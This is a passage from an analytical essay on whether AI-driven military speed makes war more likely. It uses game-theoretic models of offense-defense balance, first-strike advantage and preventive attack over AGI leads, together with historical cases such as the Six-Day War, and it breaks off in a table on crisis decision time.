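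| Advantage | Attacker's chance of winning | Average number of operations | Cost of war | Chance needed for attack to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 for defenders | 25% | 4 | 0.60 | 88% |
| None | 50% | 2 | 0.30 | 70% |
| 2 to 1 for attackers | 67% | 1.5 | 0.225 | 66% |
| 3 to 1 for attackers | 75% | 1.3 | 0.20 | 65% |
| 10 to 1 for attackers | 91% | 1.1 | 0.165 | 64% |

Attacking is worthwhile in the last three rows, but at 2 to 1 only because the war has become shorter. If the war still cost 0.30, the attacker would need a 70% chance of winning, which it doesn't have, so it would not attack. In this model, then, shorter wars themselves cause more wars.

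As the attackers' advantage grows, the welfare of the two states first falls and then partly recovers. The states do best when defence is strong, because a few arms are enough to keep the peace. They do second best when attack is very strong, since wars are likely but small and short, and the winner can then disarm. They do worst in between, where they spend heavily on arms in peacetime and fight long, large wars when peace fails. If defence is strong today, a modest gain for attackers from AI would therefore do harm, and only an enormous one could reach the range where welfare recovers.

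Bressler and colleagues go further and argue that a large jump in the attackers' advantage can leave states better off than they were in an expensive peace. Coe, in *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, also argues that some wars improve on the peace they replace. But Bressler and colleagues' proof mistakenly compares one state's result from war with both states' combined result from peace. If we compare combined results for both war and peace, and take the attackers' advantage to its extreme, war is better only if each state's peacetime spending on arms exceeds half of c + δ(1 − μ). With the paper's illustrative values, that is 47.5% of each state's resources every year. Nazi Germany's rearmament, the paper's own example of a peace too expensive to last, took 20% of national income in 1938. The result can therefore hold, but with these values only if each state spends more than twice that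 share on arms in peacetime.

### What the model leaves out

The right-hand side of the U depends heavily on the assumption that the loser disappears. If the loser instead survived with its territory, the winner took only the disputed stake, both kept arming, and each bore the cost of the war, an attacker in the example would need a 75% chance of winning when war cost 0.1. If it cost 0.3, even certain victory would not be enough. War is less tempting under these assumptions because winning is worth far less, even though losing is less terrible. But war also no longer ends the arms race, and the same two states can fight again. Austria was at war with Napoleon again in 1809, four years after he took Vienna.

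Conquest has sometimes ended a long era of war. Better siege engines and permanent armies helped the state of Qin conquer its rivals in nine years and unify China in 221 BC. Siege cannon helped Japan's warlords unify their country in the late sixteenth century. But Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who completed the unification by 1590, was left with a huge idle army, and in 1592 he sent it to invade Korea. The war lasted six years and killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Bressler and colleagues cite the invasion to show how an expensive army can make peace unattractive, but it also counts against their assumption that a victor no longer needs such an army. Advocates of AI speed, however, mostly want to disarm or coerce a rival and seldom propose to annex it.

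The two states in the model are also equal, while much of the enthusiasm for military AI concerns a lead over rivals. Fearon warns against confusing such a lead with an offensive advantage. A lead that helps one state win changes the balance of power, but the offense-defense balance changes only if attacking becomes more attractive relative to defending. Tanks supposedly favoured attackers in the 1930s, when only Germany had worked out how to use them. By the 1970s, both NATO and the Warsaw Pact had large tank forces, and many analysts thought defence had the advantage.

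Both states in the table also know how large the attacker's advantage is, but real governments have often overestimated their prospects in attack. In the table, a government that wrongly believes attackers have a 3 to 1 advantage will go to war expecting a 75% chance of victory after one or two operations. If neither side actually has an advantage, its chance is 50% and the war will probably be longer. Wars would then be as frequent as if attackers really had the advantage, but they would not be as short.

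### Why decisive wars might deter

Fearon argued that easy conquest can also make governments more cautious, because a ruler who goes to war may then win everything or lose everything. When defence is strong, a ruler can fight over a border province for years without much danger to the capital.

In his example, two states share a region, and each minds losing its last territory more than it values adding to a large holding. He represents this by valuing a share x at its square root. If war brings either total victory or total defeat, with equal chances, its average value is 0.5, the same as holding a quarter of the region for certain. If a stalemate that leaves each state with half is also possible, and all three outcomes are equally likely, the average value rises to 0.57, the same as holding 32% of the region. The average share is half in both cases, but the possibility of stalemate makes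 war less risky and therefore more attractive. It also narrows the bargaining range from 0.25–0.75 to 0.32–0.68.

European history gives this idea some support. Fearon compared the period from 1648 to 1789, when armies spent years besieging fortresses, with the period from 1815 to 1913, when mass armies, better roads and eventually railways made quick victories possible.

| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
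|---|---|---|
| Wars involving a great power, per year | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Wars between great powers, per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of wars involving a great power | 4 years | under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths among the great powers, per war | 152,000 | 39,000 |

Wars became rarer and shorter, which is the best evidence for the advocates of speed. Multiplying the number of wars by the average deaths per war gives about 34,000 battle deaths a year among the great powers in the first period and 7,000 in the second. But the second period ends in 1913, and the great-power wars of the twentieth century killed an average of 4.3 million soldiers each.

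Fearon attributes the nineteenth-century peace only partly to military technology. After the French Revolution, rulers also had to justify their wars to their own people. No great-power monarch lost the throne after a war between 1648 and the Revolution, but between 1815 and 1975, 44% of regimes that started and lost a war fell violently during it or within three years. He also gives weight to the diplomatic settlement of 1815, which resolved many old disputes. As further evidence of caution, he notes that great powers won about 53% of the wars they started in the eighteenth century and 74% in the nineteenth. The increase could mean that they chose their wars more carefully, but attackers would also win more often if attacking had become easier.

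AI speed would deter in this way only if it made total defeat more likely for both sides. A government that trusts its lead in AI may see little risk of defeat, and it can strike a weak opponent from a distance without putting its own capital within reach. Fearon's argument implies that such safe wars will be common. Britain, protected by the Channel, fought 19 wars between 1815 and 1980, many of them on the edges of its empire. Germany, with the most exposed borders of any great power, fought fewer than half as many. AI speed might therefore make the strongest states more careful with one another but make it easier for them to attack weaker states.

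### Evidence on the theory itself

Fearon judged whether attack or defence had the advantage by looking at the wars, and counted short, decisive ones as evidence that attack was strong. This is a reasonable way to find out whether easy attack makes wars frequent, but it cannot show that easy attack makes them short, because he used shortness to identify easy attack. Bressler and colleagues don't show this either, since they assume that stalemates become rarer as attack becomes stronger. Both works therefore leave open whether easy attack shortens wars, which matters a great deal for AI speed.

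Tests that measure the offense–defense balance separately have not found the expected link between an advantage for attackers and shorter wars. Nilsson (2012), in *Offense–Defense Balance, War Duration, and the Security Dilemma*, examined wars from 1817 to 1992 and found that they were not shorter in periods favouring attackers. Nilsson's thesis, *War and Unreason*, tested several measures of the balance with statistical models of how likely a continuing war is to end at each point, and none was associated with the length of wars. Nilsson concludes that governments should have less to fear in periods favouring attackers than the classic argument suggests, because the prospect of a long war discourages attack, but that would follow only if governments knew that the war would be long.

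The claim about frequency has slightly better support. Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested whether shifts in the balance between attack and defence predicted the number of wars and lesser military disputes in the world, and their results cast doubt on the claim. But in the data Fearon used, 88% of the wars between states since 1815 were between neighbours or countries less than 150 miles apart by sea. This fits the theory because distance makes attacking harder, although neighbours also have more to quarrel about. The long peace between nuclear powers also fits, if weapons that make conquest suicidal count as an advantage for defence.

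These negative results may partly reflect poor measurement. A single figure for a whole era averages over different pairs of countries, and Napoleon's invasions of Austria and Russia went very differently in the same decade. But if analysts cannot measure the balance for one pair of countries in advance, they cannot predict how AI will change it either. Apart from the quantity of arms, the parameter m covers everything that affects an attacker's chances, including geography, doctrine, nationalism and the fear of massacre. Keir Lieber, a critic of the theory, argued for confining the concept to technology, and doubted that analysts could judge objectively which weapons favour attackers.

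Stephen Biddle emphasised how armies fight particular campaigns. A defender that holds several lines, gives ground and keeps reserves for a counterattack can stop an assault that would break through a single line. The German army took three million Soviet prisoners in the second half of 1941, largely by encircling forces deployed too far forward. At Kursk in 1943, Soviet defences in depth stopped a major German tank offensive. Bressler and colleagues point out that the Soviet Union had the space to lose battles while it learned, whereas France in 1940 did not. Fast AI targeting would likewise do most damage to a force crowded along the border. A defender that dispersed in time, or had room to retreat, would avoid much of this disadvantage.

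### Whether AI speed favours attackers

The same software can often help both attackers and defenders. Swarms of cheap drones could overwhelm air defences and clear the way for crewed aircraft, but autonomy and AI can also improve those defences, as *Swords and Shields* points out. Fast targeting helps an invader destroy defending artillery and a defender destroy the invader's columns. Yet many writers have assumed that new technologies such as drones help attackers, and Calcara, Gilli and colleagues object in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?* that most of them never tested this.

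The effect may also depend on how many weapons each side has. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides' forces grow equally. In one of their models, an attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front. The defender doesn't know which, so it spreads its forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates. Only a limited force can fit at each point, and the attacker loses two units for every defending unit it destroys. Taking a division as the most that can fit at one point, their formula gives these results:

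| Divisions on each side | Attacking divisions that break through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

When both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because it can send a larger force against thinly held points. With further growth, the defender benefits because it can hold every point strongly enough. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered flaws in software. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds five at random, the attacker will on average know of 2.5 that the defender has missed, but if both find all ten, the attacker will have none left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may also hold for defence against drone swarms but probably not for missile defence. AI that lets both sides produce and control far more drones could therefore favour attackers for some years and defenders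 afterwards.

Surveillance also matters a great deal in the invasion model, where the attacker breaks through only because the defender doesn't know where to concentrate. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, a long Allied deception campaign kept German forces spread along the coast. Constant surveillance by satellites and drones, with AI to sort through the images, would make an attacker's build-up much harder to hide. If the defender could see the attack coming and match it at the chosen point, an attacker with equal forces would never get the two-to-one superiority it needs. But the defender would still have to move its reserves there in time, and the attacker could use its own surveillance and fast targeting to strike them on the way.

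Surveillance and fast targeting endanger whichever side has to move. On land this is usually the attacker, because the defender can wait under cover. Drones seem to have helped defenders in this way in Ukraine. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, argue that drones could also help Taiwan by wearing down an invading force and disrupting its supplies. They add that Taiwan would need cheap drones, factories that can keep producing them in wartime, new doctrine and ways to counter Chinese drones.

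Attackers have better prospects against fixed targets such as airfields, radars and depots. The Cipher Brief reports that drone swarms can navigate a static site, such as a military base, more easily than a moving force. An attacker with fast AI planning could try to hit hundreds of these targets before the defender reacted. Automated interception would reduce the damage, but how much would depend on the numbers and prices of drones and interceptors.

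On this evidence, AI speed probably helps attackers more with destroying fixed targets than with taking and holding territory. A government may be tempted to attack because the first operation looks quick and cheap, but in the model, the benefits on the far side of the U come from conquering the rival and no longer needing an army. A government that can only bomb its rival would still need an army, because the rival can rebuild.

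## The incentive to strike first

Airfields, radars and depots are easiest to destroy before their owner expects an attack, so a government that could never conquer its rival may still want to strike first. Its first-strike advantage is how much more likely it is to win if it attacks first rather than second. This advantage can be large if, for example, both sides leave their aircraft parked in the open.

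AI speed could increase the advantage of striking first and so make preemptive war more tempting. A government that expects a rival to make progress in military AI could also be tempted to start a preventive war, years before the rival is ready to fight.

### Deals that neither side can trust

Fearon illustrates preemption with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than face each other in a gunfight. Both would gain from promising to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise. Knowing that they will meet again doesn't help, because if one breaks the promise and kills the other, the victim can't retaliate.

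Governments can be in the same position. Suppose A's chance of winning a war against B is 0.70 if A strikes first, 0.50 if B does and 0.60 if both attack at once. Let cA and cB be the damage war does to each side, as a fraction of the value of what is in dispute. A surprise attack is then worth 0.70 − cA to A and 0.50 − cB to B. A will keep to a settlement only if its share is larger than 0.70 − cA, and B only if A's share is smaller than 0.50 + cB. If the damage to each side is 0.15, any share for A between 0.55 and 0.65 satisfies both. If it is 0.05, A needs more than 0.65 but B will accept only a share for A below 0.55, so no settlement can hold.

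A's chance of winning is pf if it strikes first and ps if it strikes second. In general, no peaceful deal is self-enforcing when the first-strike advantage, pf − ps, is larger than the two countries' combined costs of war, cA + cB. In the example, the advantage is 0.20, which is less than combined costs of 0.30 but more than combined costs of 0.10. AI speed could push the advantage above the combined costs both by raising the advantage and by lowering the costs.

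This is a commitment problem. Even when war inflicts a loss of only 0.05 on each government, both would do better under a deal that gives A a 0.60 share than by attacking at the same moment. But each could do even better by breaking the deal and attacking first.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages alone often start wars. Leaders would have to believe that one side was bound to attack whatever they agreed, yet the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks first-strike advantages usually do harm by narrowing the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other causes of war more dangerous. This argument is reassuring only if military technology changes slowly. An army can update its targeting software in weeks, so two countries could enter a crisis with a first-strike advantage that neither had during the last one.

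### Fear that feeds on itself

A government may also attack even though it would prefer peace, because it fears that the other side is about to attack. The American economist Thomas Schelling compared this to a householder with a gun who meets an armed burglar at night. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players' fears of attack could multiply, as each came to fear the other's fear. In the running example, suppose war costs each side 0.15 and A holds 0.60 of the stake, which it keeps if neither side attacks. A gets 0.55 on average if it strikes first, 0.45 if both attack at once and 0.35 if it waits and B attacks. If q is the chance that B will attack, waiting is worth 0.60 − 0.25q to A and attacking is worth 0.55 − 0.10q. Attacking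 is better for A when q is more than one third, and the same calculation for B gives the same threshold.

| A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and second | Shares for A that can hold | Chance of enemy attack above which A strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65, 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.70 | 67% |
| 0.70, 0.50 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 33% |
| 0.74, 0.46 | 0.59 to 0.61 | 7% |
| 0.76, 0.44 | none | 0% |

In the third row, peace is still possible, but a little suspicion can end it. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B will attack for reasons of its own. That alone would not make A strike, but A knows that B has the same worry and may attack out of fear. If that fear adds three percentage points, the total is 8% and A strikes. In the second row, the same suspicions would make no difference.

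In 1989 the political scientist Robert Powell replied, in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, that rational adversaries need not fall into this spiral. If both governments prefer peace and each knows that the other does, neither has an initial fear that could multiply. Fearon also thinks it far-fetched that two governments would fail to coordinate if that were their only problem, since they could talk. A frightened government can also back down, which may leave it better off than even a successful first strike would.

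These replies are convincing for a slow crisis between governments that understand each other. They are weaker when one side seriously doubts the other's intentions, because a government planning a surprise attack would also say that it wanted peace. Talking also takes time, and a government that expects to lose its radars in the first minutes of a war may think it has no time to talk.

### How often it has happened

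Preemptive wars have been rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in the Korean War in 1950 and the Six-Day War of 1967. Reiter attributed this partly to the political consequences of attacking first, which can lose a government its allies and unite its enemies.

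If the attacker loses an extra 0.08 in support by striking first, the model's range of deals that can hold widens by 0.08 at each end. With ordinary war costs of 0.05 for each side, A will now accept anything above 0.57 and B will accept anything up to 0.63, so peace is possible where it was not before.

The Six-Day War is the clearest of the three cases. In May 1967 Egypt moved large forces into the Sinai, expelled the United Nations peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel called up its reserves, which took so many people from their jobs that the country could not wait for long. On 30 May Jordan signed a defence pact with Egypt.

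On the morning of 5 June, after Egypt's dawn patrols had landed, almost the whole Israeli air force attacked Egyptian airfields, leaving only about a dozen fighters at home. Within a few hours it had destroyed most of Egypt's combat aircraft, nearly all of them on the ground. Israeli troops then advanced across Sinai with control of the air, and the fighting ended on 10 June.

Both sides could gain from striking first because their air forces were on a few known bases. But Israel would probably have won without striking first. In late May 1967, President Lyndon Johnson told Israel's foreign minister that American intelligence expected Israel to defeat Egypt even if Egypt attacked. Israel's main gain from striking first was probably that it lost far fewer people.

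A first strike that only reduces the attacker's losses creates no commitment problem, but fear of being attacked can still lead to war. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.60 whoever attacks, but losses from fighting are 0.05 for the attacker and 0.25 for the victim, or 0.15 each if they attack together. A and B then have the same payoffs as in the second row of the table, so either will strike if it sees more than a one-third chance of being attacked. A fast AI-enabled strike could therefore make preemption tempting without changing either side's chance of winning.

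Whether Egypt was about to attack is disputed. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's chief of staff in 1967, later said he did not believe that Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, had wanted war. Nasser expected an Israeli strike but chose to absorb it rather than look like the aggressor, and his vice-president was due in Washington on 7 June for talks. Waiting might have led to a settlement, but Israel's leaders believed that delay would weaken their position.

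Six years later, Israel chose not to strike first. On the morning of 6 October 1973, hours before Egypt and Syria attacked, the chief of staff proposed a preemptive air strike, but Prime Minister Golda Meir refused because Israel would need American help. Israel's losses were heavy, but the United States flew in weapons. This supports Reiter's explanation, since Meir knew an attack was coming and still thought striking first would do too much political damage.

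Reiter counted three preemptive wars, which suggests they are rare, but one was the First World War, so the count is less reassuring about the harm they can do. The count also comes from wars fought with weapons that usually left leaders days or weeks to decide.

### Forces that depend on networks

A military that uses AI to find targets, decide and strike faster depends on sensors, data links and computers. The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider argued in *The Capability/Vulnerability Paradox and Military Revolutions* (2019) that such digital dependence invites attack. An enemy can gain a great deal by disabling these networks at the start of a war, and the military that relies on them has a reason to use them before that happens.

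In the running example, suppose AI raises A's chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.80 if it strikes first with its networks intact. If B disables them first, A's chance falls from 0.50 to 0.40, because its troops no longer know how to fight without them. A is no stronger on average, but the first-strike advantage has doubled to 0.40. If war costs each side 0.15, no deal can hold. If A trains its troops to fight without the network and lays spare cables, raising its chance after a surprise attack to 0.55, the advantage falls to 0.25, and a deal can hold again if it gives A a share between 0.65 and 0.70. These precautions make A safer partly because B has less to gain from attacking.

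Autonomous weapons could create the same pressure at shorter range. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer warned that opposing swarms would have to react to each other within seconds. If a swarm that waits for human approval is likely to be destroyed, its owner has a strong reason to let it fire without it, and to fire first if a clash seems certain.

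A government that could lose its sensors or command posts within minutes has three main options. It can attack early, authorize local commanders or machines in advance to respond, or disperse its forces so that a surprise attack destroys less.

Horowitz discusses delegation mainly for nuclear weapons. If governments fear losing a fast conventional war before they can think, they may adopt launch on warning (firing as soon as sensors report an attack) or pre-delegation (giving local commanders authority to fire). The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for a similar purpose. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond.

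Delegation can make a deliberate first strike less attractive, because the attacker can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the leadership. But it also makes it easier to start a war by mistake. Dispersal reduces what an attacker can gain without requiring anyone to give up control. But aircraft and launchers leaving their bases in a crisis may look like preparation for an attack, so dispersing them in peacetime is safer.

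AI could also give the defender better warning. Horowitz points out that if software recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders get back some of the time that faster weapons have taken from them. The warning still has to reach someone who can use it. In 1967 a Jordanian radar station detected the Israeli aircraft on their way to Egypt and sent a warning, but the Egyptians had just changed their codes and could not read it.

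### Forces that survive an attack

The most dependable protection against a first strike is a force that can survive it and retaliate, known as a second-strike capability. If nuclear retaliation would make even certain victory worse than peace, the advantage of striking first gives neither side a reason to break a peace agreement. The danger returns if one side believes it can destroy the other's weapons before they are launched.

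AI might encourage a state to believe that it could destroy an enemy's missiles in a first strike. According to Horowitz, drones could follow mobile missile launchers, and algorithms could combine data from many sensors almost in real time. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could help track submarines that carry nuclear missiles.

After finding a launcher, the attacker has to send its position to a weapon, which must arrive before the launcher moves. The attacker has to do this for every launcher at nearly the same moment. For submarines, Horowitz notes that physics limits underwater communication, and that the number of sensors needed would require advances in batteries and miniaturisation as well as AI.

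Destroying all of a country's nuclear weapons in a first strike can be unlikely even when each weapon is very likely to be destroyed. Suppose the defender has 100 nuclear weapons in separate places and AI gives the attacker a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 90%, it would need about a 99.9% chance of destroying each weapon. But the chances might not be independent. A cyberattack on a shared command system could disable many weapons at once, while one successful kind of decoy could save many of them.

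In an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unlikely to make a disarming strike reliable. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand. The defender could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks, or move its missile submarines into large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy submarines could not follow. For these reasons, Fearon thinks a planned nuclear first strike is unlikely, and he worries more about mutual fear in an intense crisis. AI can cause that fear even if it would not make a first strike work, as long as it leads one side to suspect that the other thinks it would.

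Horowitz (2026) treats a government's confidence in its ability to strike second as the main variable. The more confident it is, the less reason it has to take risks with AI, such as automating early warning. This may be why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of their nuclear forces. Russia, which sees itself as weaker in conventional war, has developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, and Russian sources have discussed uncrewed nuclear bombers. Horowitz suggests that North Korea and Pakistan might also be tempted by automation, but says only future evidence can settle the question.

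The argument that nuclear weapons deter first strikes is strongest for a few nuclear powers. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and even those that do would hesitate to use them over the loss of a radar network. AI speed could therefore make conventional first strikes more tempting while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. But where the same satellites and command posts serve both conventional and nuclear forces, a conventional attack on them might look like the start of a nuclear strike.

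### Attacking before a rival grows stronger

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* traces both preemptive and preventive war to large, rapid shifts in power. In preemption the shift happens when one side strikes, while in prevention it happens as one side grows stronger and the other has to decide whether to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

In Fearon's model of preventive war, A and B divide the same stake every year, forever. If the discount factor δ is again 0.9 and the whole stake is worth 1 a year, owning it forever is worth 10. A's chance of winning a war is p1 this year, then rises to p2 next year and stays there. The winner of a war takes the stake forever, and the war costs B a one-time amount cB.

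Suppose p1 is 0.5 and cB is 1, or one year's worth of the whole stake. If B fights now, it gets half of 10 on average, minus 1, which is 4. If it waits and A's chance of winning rises to 0.8, a war next year would be worth only 1 to B. A will then offer B 0.1 of the stake a year, just enough for B to accept. The most A can offer to keep the peace until then is the entire stake this year. B attacks because waiting would give it 1 now plus 0.9 times 1 later, or 1.9 in total, which is less than the 4 it expects from fighting now.

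If A's chance will rise only to 0.55, a war next year would be worth 3.5 to B. The most A can offer B for waiting is then 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, which is more than the 4 B would get by attacking now, so B can accept peace. In general, B attacks when δp2 − p1 is larger than cB(1 − δ)². The right-hand side is 0.01 in both cases, while the left-hand side is 0.22 for a rise to 0.8 and −0.005 for a rise to 0.55. With these numbers, B attacks if A's chance will rise above about 0.57.

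Even when the rise is to 0.8, there is a deal that both sides would prefer to war. If A could promise B 0.45 of the stake every year, B would get 4.5 and A would get 5.5, while war now is worth 4 to each if their costs are the same. But next year A could cut B's share to 0.1, and B would have to accept. Fearon stresses that B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once A is stronger, not because it expects an invasion.

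How quickly the balance shifts matters more than how far. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in ten yearly steps of 0.03, the condition for attack is never met, because each year A can compensate B for its small coming loss. An AI advantage that spreads slowly through an army is therefore much less dangerous than one that arrives all at once, even if the total shift is the same.

Moderate changes in the cost of war barely move the tipping point for a preventive attack. Doubling B's cost from 1 to 2 raises it only from 0.567 to 0.578. Lower costs therefore increase the danger of preemption far more than the danger of prevention. Only very high costs would stop B from attacking a rival whose chance of winning will rise to 0.8. At such costs A could take everything next year, so B would get only this year's stake by waiting, and it would still attack unless war cost it more than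 4.

The prospect of one side losing its lead can be as dangerous as the prospect of one side gaining a lead. Suppose B has the better military AI today, so A's chance of winning is 0.4, but A will catch up within a year and raise its chance to 0.6. The left-hand side is then 0.14, and B attacks while it is still ahead. Because military software is easy to copy, leads are smaller on average, but the states that hold them also have less time to use them.

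### Whether an AI lead would provoke an attack

The largest shift anyone expects from AI would come from AGI or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A country with a decisive lead in either could break any treaty it had signed, because nobody would be strong enough to punish it. Its rivals would face an extreme form of the commitment problem.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang built a strategy on this expectation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr summarise it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) as a situation in which any state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. Fear of sabotage is supposed to discourage the bid.

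Root (2026) uses game theory to reach a similar prediction in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. If the United States and China choose only once between cooperation and sabotage, both choose sabotage, although they would grow fastest by cooperating. A single choice leaves out the chance to reward cooperation later, which often sustains it. But if the winner of the race could ignore everyone else afterwards, there might be no later round in which to punish the winner.

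Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also contributed to the Perry World House collection, argues that Cold War stability took decades of diplomacy to build, while AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. A government might attack on incomplete information if it thought a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent. Brundage calls this preemptive war, but an attack to stop a rival from acquiring a capability is preventive.

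*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives reasons to worry that a state would strike first and reasons to doubt it. The United States risked nuclear war in 1962 rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might run a similar risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan is an obvious place for such a crisis because of its chip industry.

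Taiwan's chips also make compromise harder, because whichever side controls them would be stronger in later disputes. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few tiny islands near Leningrad, largely because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to demand more. The Soviet Union attacked, although Fearon thinks both governments had wanted to avoid a war. A concession over chip supplies could raise the same fear of further demands.

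Despite these pressures, Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge that preventive war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. This fits Fearon's model, since a state with a monopoly is strong now and knows what it is about to lose, while a state that is behind would have to attack a stronger rival over a danger it has not yet seen. One counterexample is the United States, which had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

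RAND's later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, repeats both conclusions. Clark (2025), in the newsletter *Import AI 430*, highlights its finding that preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Leaders' beliefs about the technology therefore matter as much as the technology itself. Officials who persuade their governments that AI will decide the next war may win larger budgets, but they also make a rival's progress look like a reason to attack.

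#### Uncertain leads

Nobody knows how much an AI lead would be worth in war. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders without concrete evidence may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that influential people in China are more sceptical than their American counterparts that language models will scale to superintelligence. But Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump as already saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and scepticism can fade quickly as AI improves.

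Doubt that A will gain an advantage also has to be strong to prevent an attack. In the example, suppose B thinks A's chance of winning will either jump to 0.8 or stay at 0.5. B will attack if it puts the probability of the jump above 22%, so it may attack even when it thinks the jump is unlikely. B could instead wait for better evidence, but only if it expected to see the jump coming in time to act.

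#### What an attack could achieve

In Fearon's model, victory settles the dispute forever, but a strike on data centres might only delay the rival. Suppose B now has half the stake, worth 0.5 a year, and expects to have only 0.1 a year from next year. Each year of delay saves B 0.4, though later years count for less. If B would lose 1 by attacking, the attack is worthwhile only if it delays A by more than three years. If B would lose only 0.2 by launching a cyberattack, a delay of one year is enough. Sabotage is therefore a more likely response to an AI lead than open war, though it could still lead to war if the victim retaliated.

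In 1981 Israel could hope to set back Iraq's nuclear programme by bombing one reactor, but AI projects offer no such target. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the rival's progress would also be unreliable, and there is no obvious threshold at which to attack.

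Governments can make an attack even less worthwhile. According to Clark, the RAND study recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres, so that AI development does not depend on a few vulnerable sites. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience and ways to counter an enemy's new AI-enabled weapons over attempts to slow a rival down. A country that can limit the harm from a rival's lead has less reason to attack before the rival gains it.

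#### Nuclear retaliation

The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. In the example, a war cost of more than 4 deters B. If an ordinary war would cost B 1 and nuclear retaliation another 50, a chance of retaliation above 6% is enough to deter it. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless, such as training software.

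Nuclear weapons also make a rival's lead less frightening. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which the side that cares more can offer to run the greater risk. North Korea has a tiny economy, but the United States, despite its superiority, has not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. If AI superiority is similarly limited, B can expect tolerable terms even after A has pulled ahead, and so has little reason to fight now.

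All this depends on nuclear deterrence surviving. The Institute for Law & AI argues that if AGI does not disrupt deterrence, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world, and that if AGI threatens it, the danger is grave whoever wins. A government that still had its deterrent but expected to lose it next year would have the strongest motive for a preventive attack or an ultimatum.

#### Sharing the gains

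A rising country has reason to reduce the danger, since it would be the target. Fearon notes that such a country may gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. In European diplomacy, states that gained territory were often expected to let their rivals gain some too, a practice called compensation. In the example, A could avoid war by keeping its chance of winning below 0.57.

For AI this might mean sharing models or chips with a rival, or accepting inspected limits on military uses. A promise to share future profits does little for B, because A can stop paying once it is stronger. Chips that B already has in its own data centres are harder to take back. But they also make B stronger in any war, and few governments that believe AI will decide the next war would give chips, the main ingredient of AI, to the country they expect to fight.

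## How shorter decision time affects miscalculation and escalation

A war can also start, or a small one can spread, without either government deciding that it would gain from fighting. This can happen when a crew misreads a radar screen, a local commander fires too early, or a reassuring message arrives after the missiles have launched. AI speed could make such accidents more or less likely, depending largely on how armed forces use the minutes it saves.

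### Where the minutes go

Suppose B's aircraft take off and head for A's border, which they will reach in 20 minutes. A has to detect them, interpret what they are doing, prepare advice for its leaders, decide, and send B a signal, such as a warning. With invented times, the crisis might run like this:

| Step | Without AI | With AI | Check that the slower work provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 2 minutes | 1 minute | A second crew or sensor confirms the contact |
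| Interpretation | 6 minutes | 1 minute | Analysts suggest harmless explanations, such as an exercise |
| Advice | 5 minutes | 1 minute | Staff officers object to a plan or propose another |
| Decision and signal | 7 minutes | 17 minutes | Leaders reconsider, and B has time to answer |

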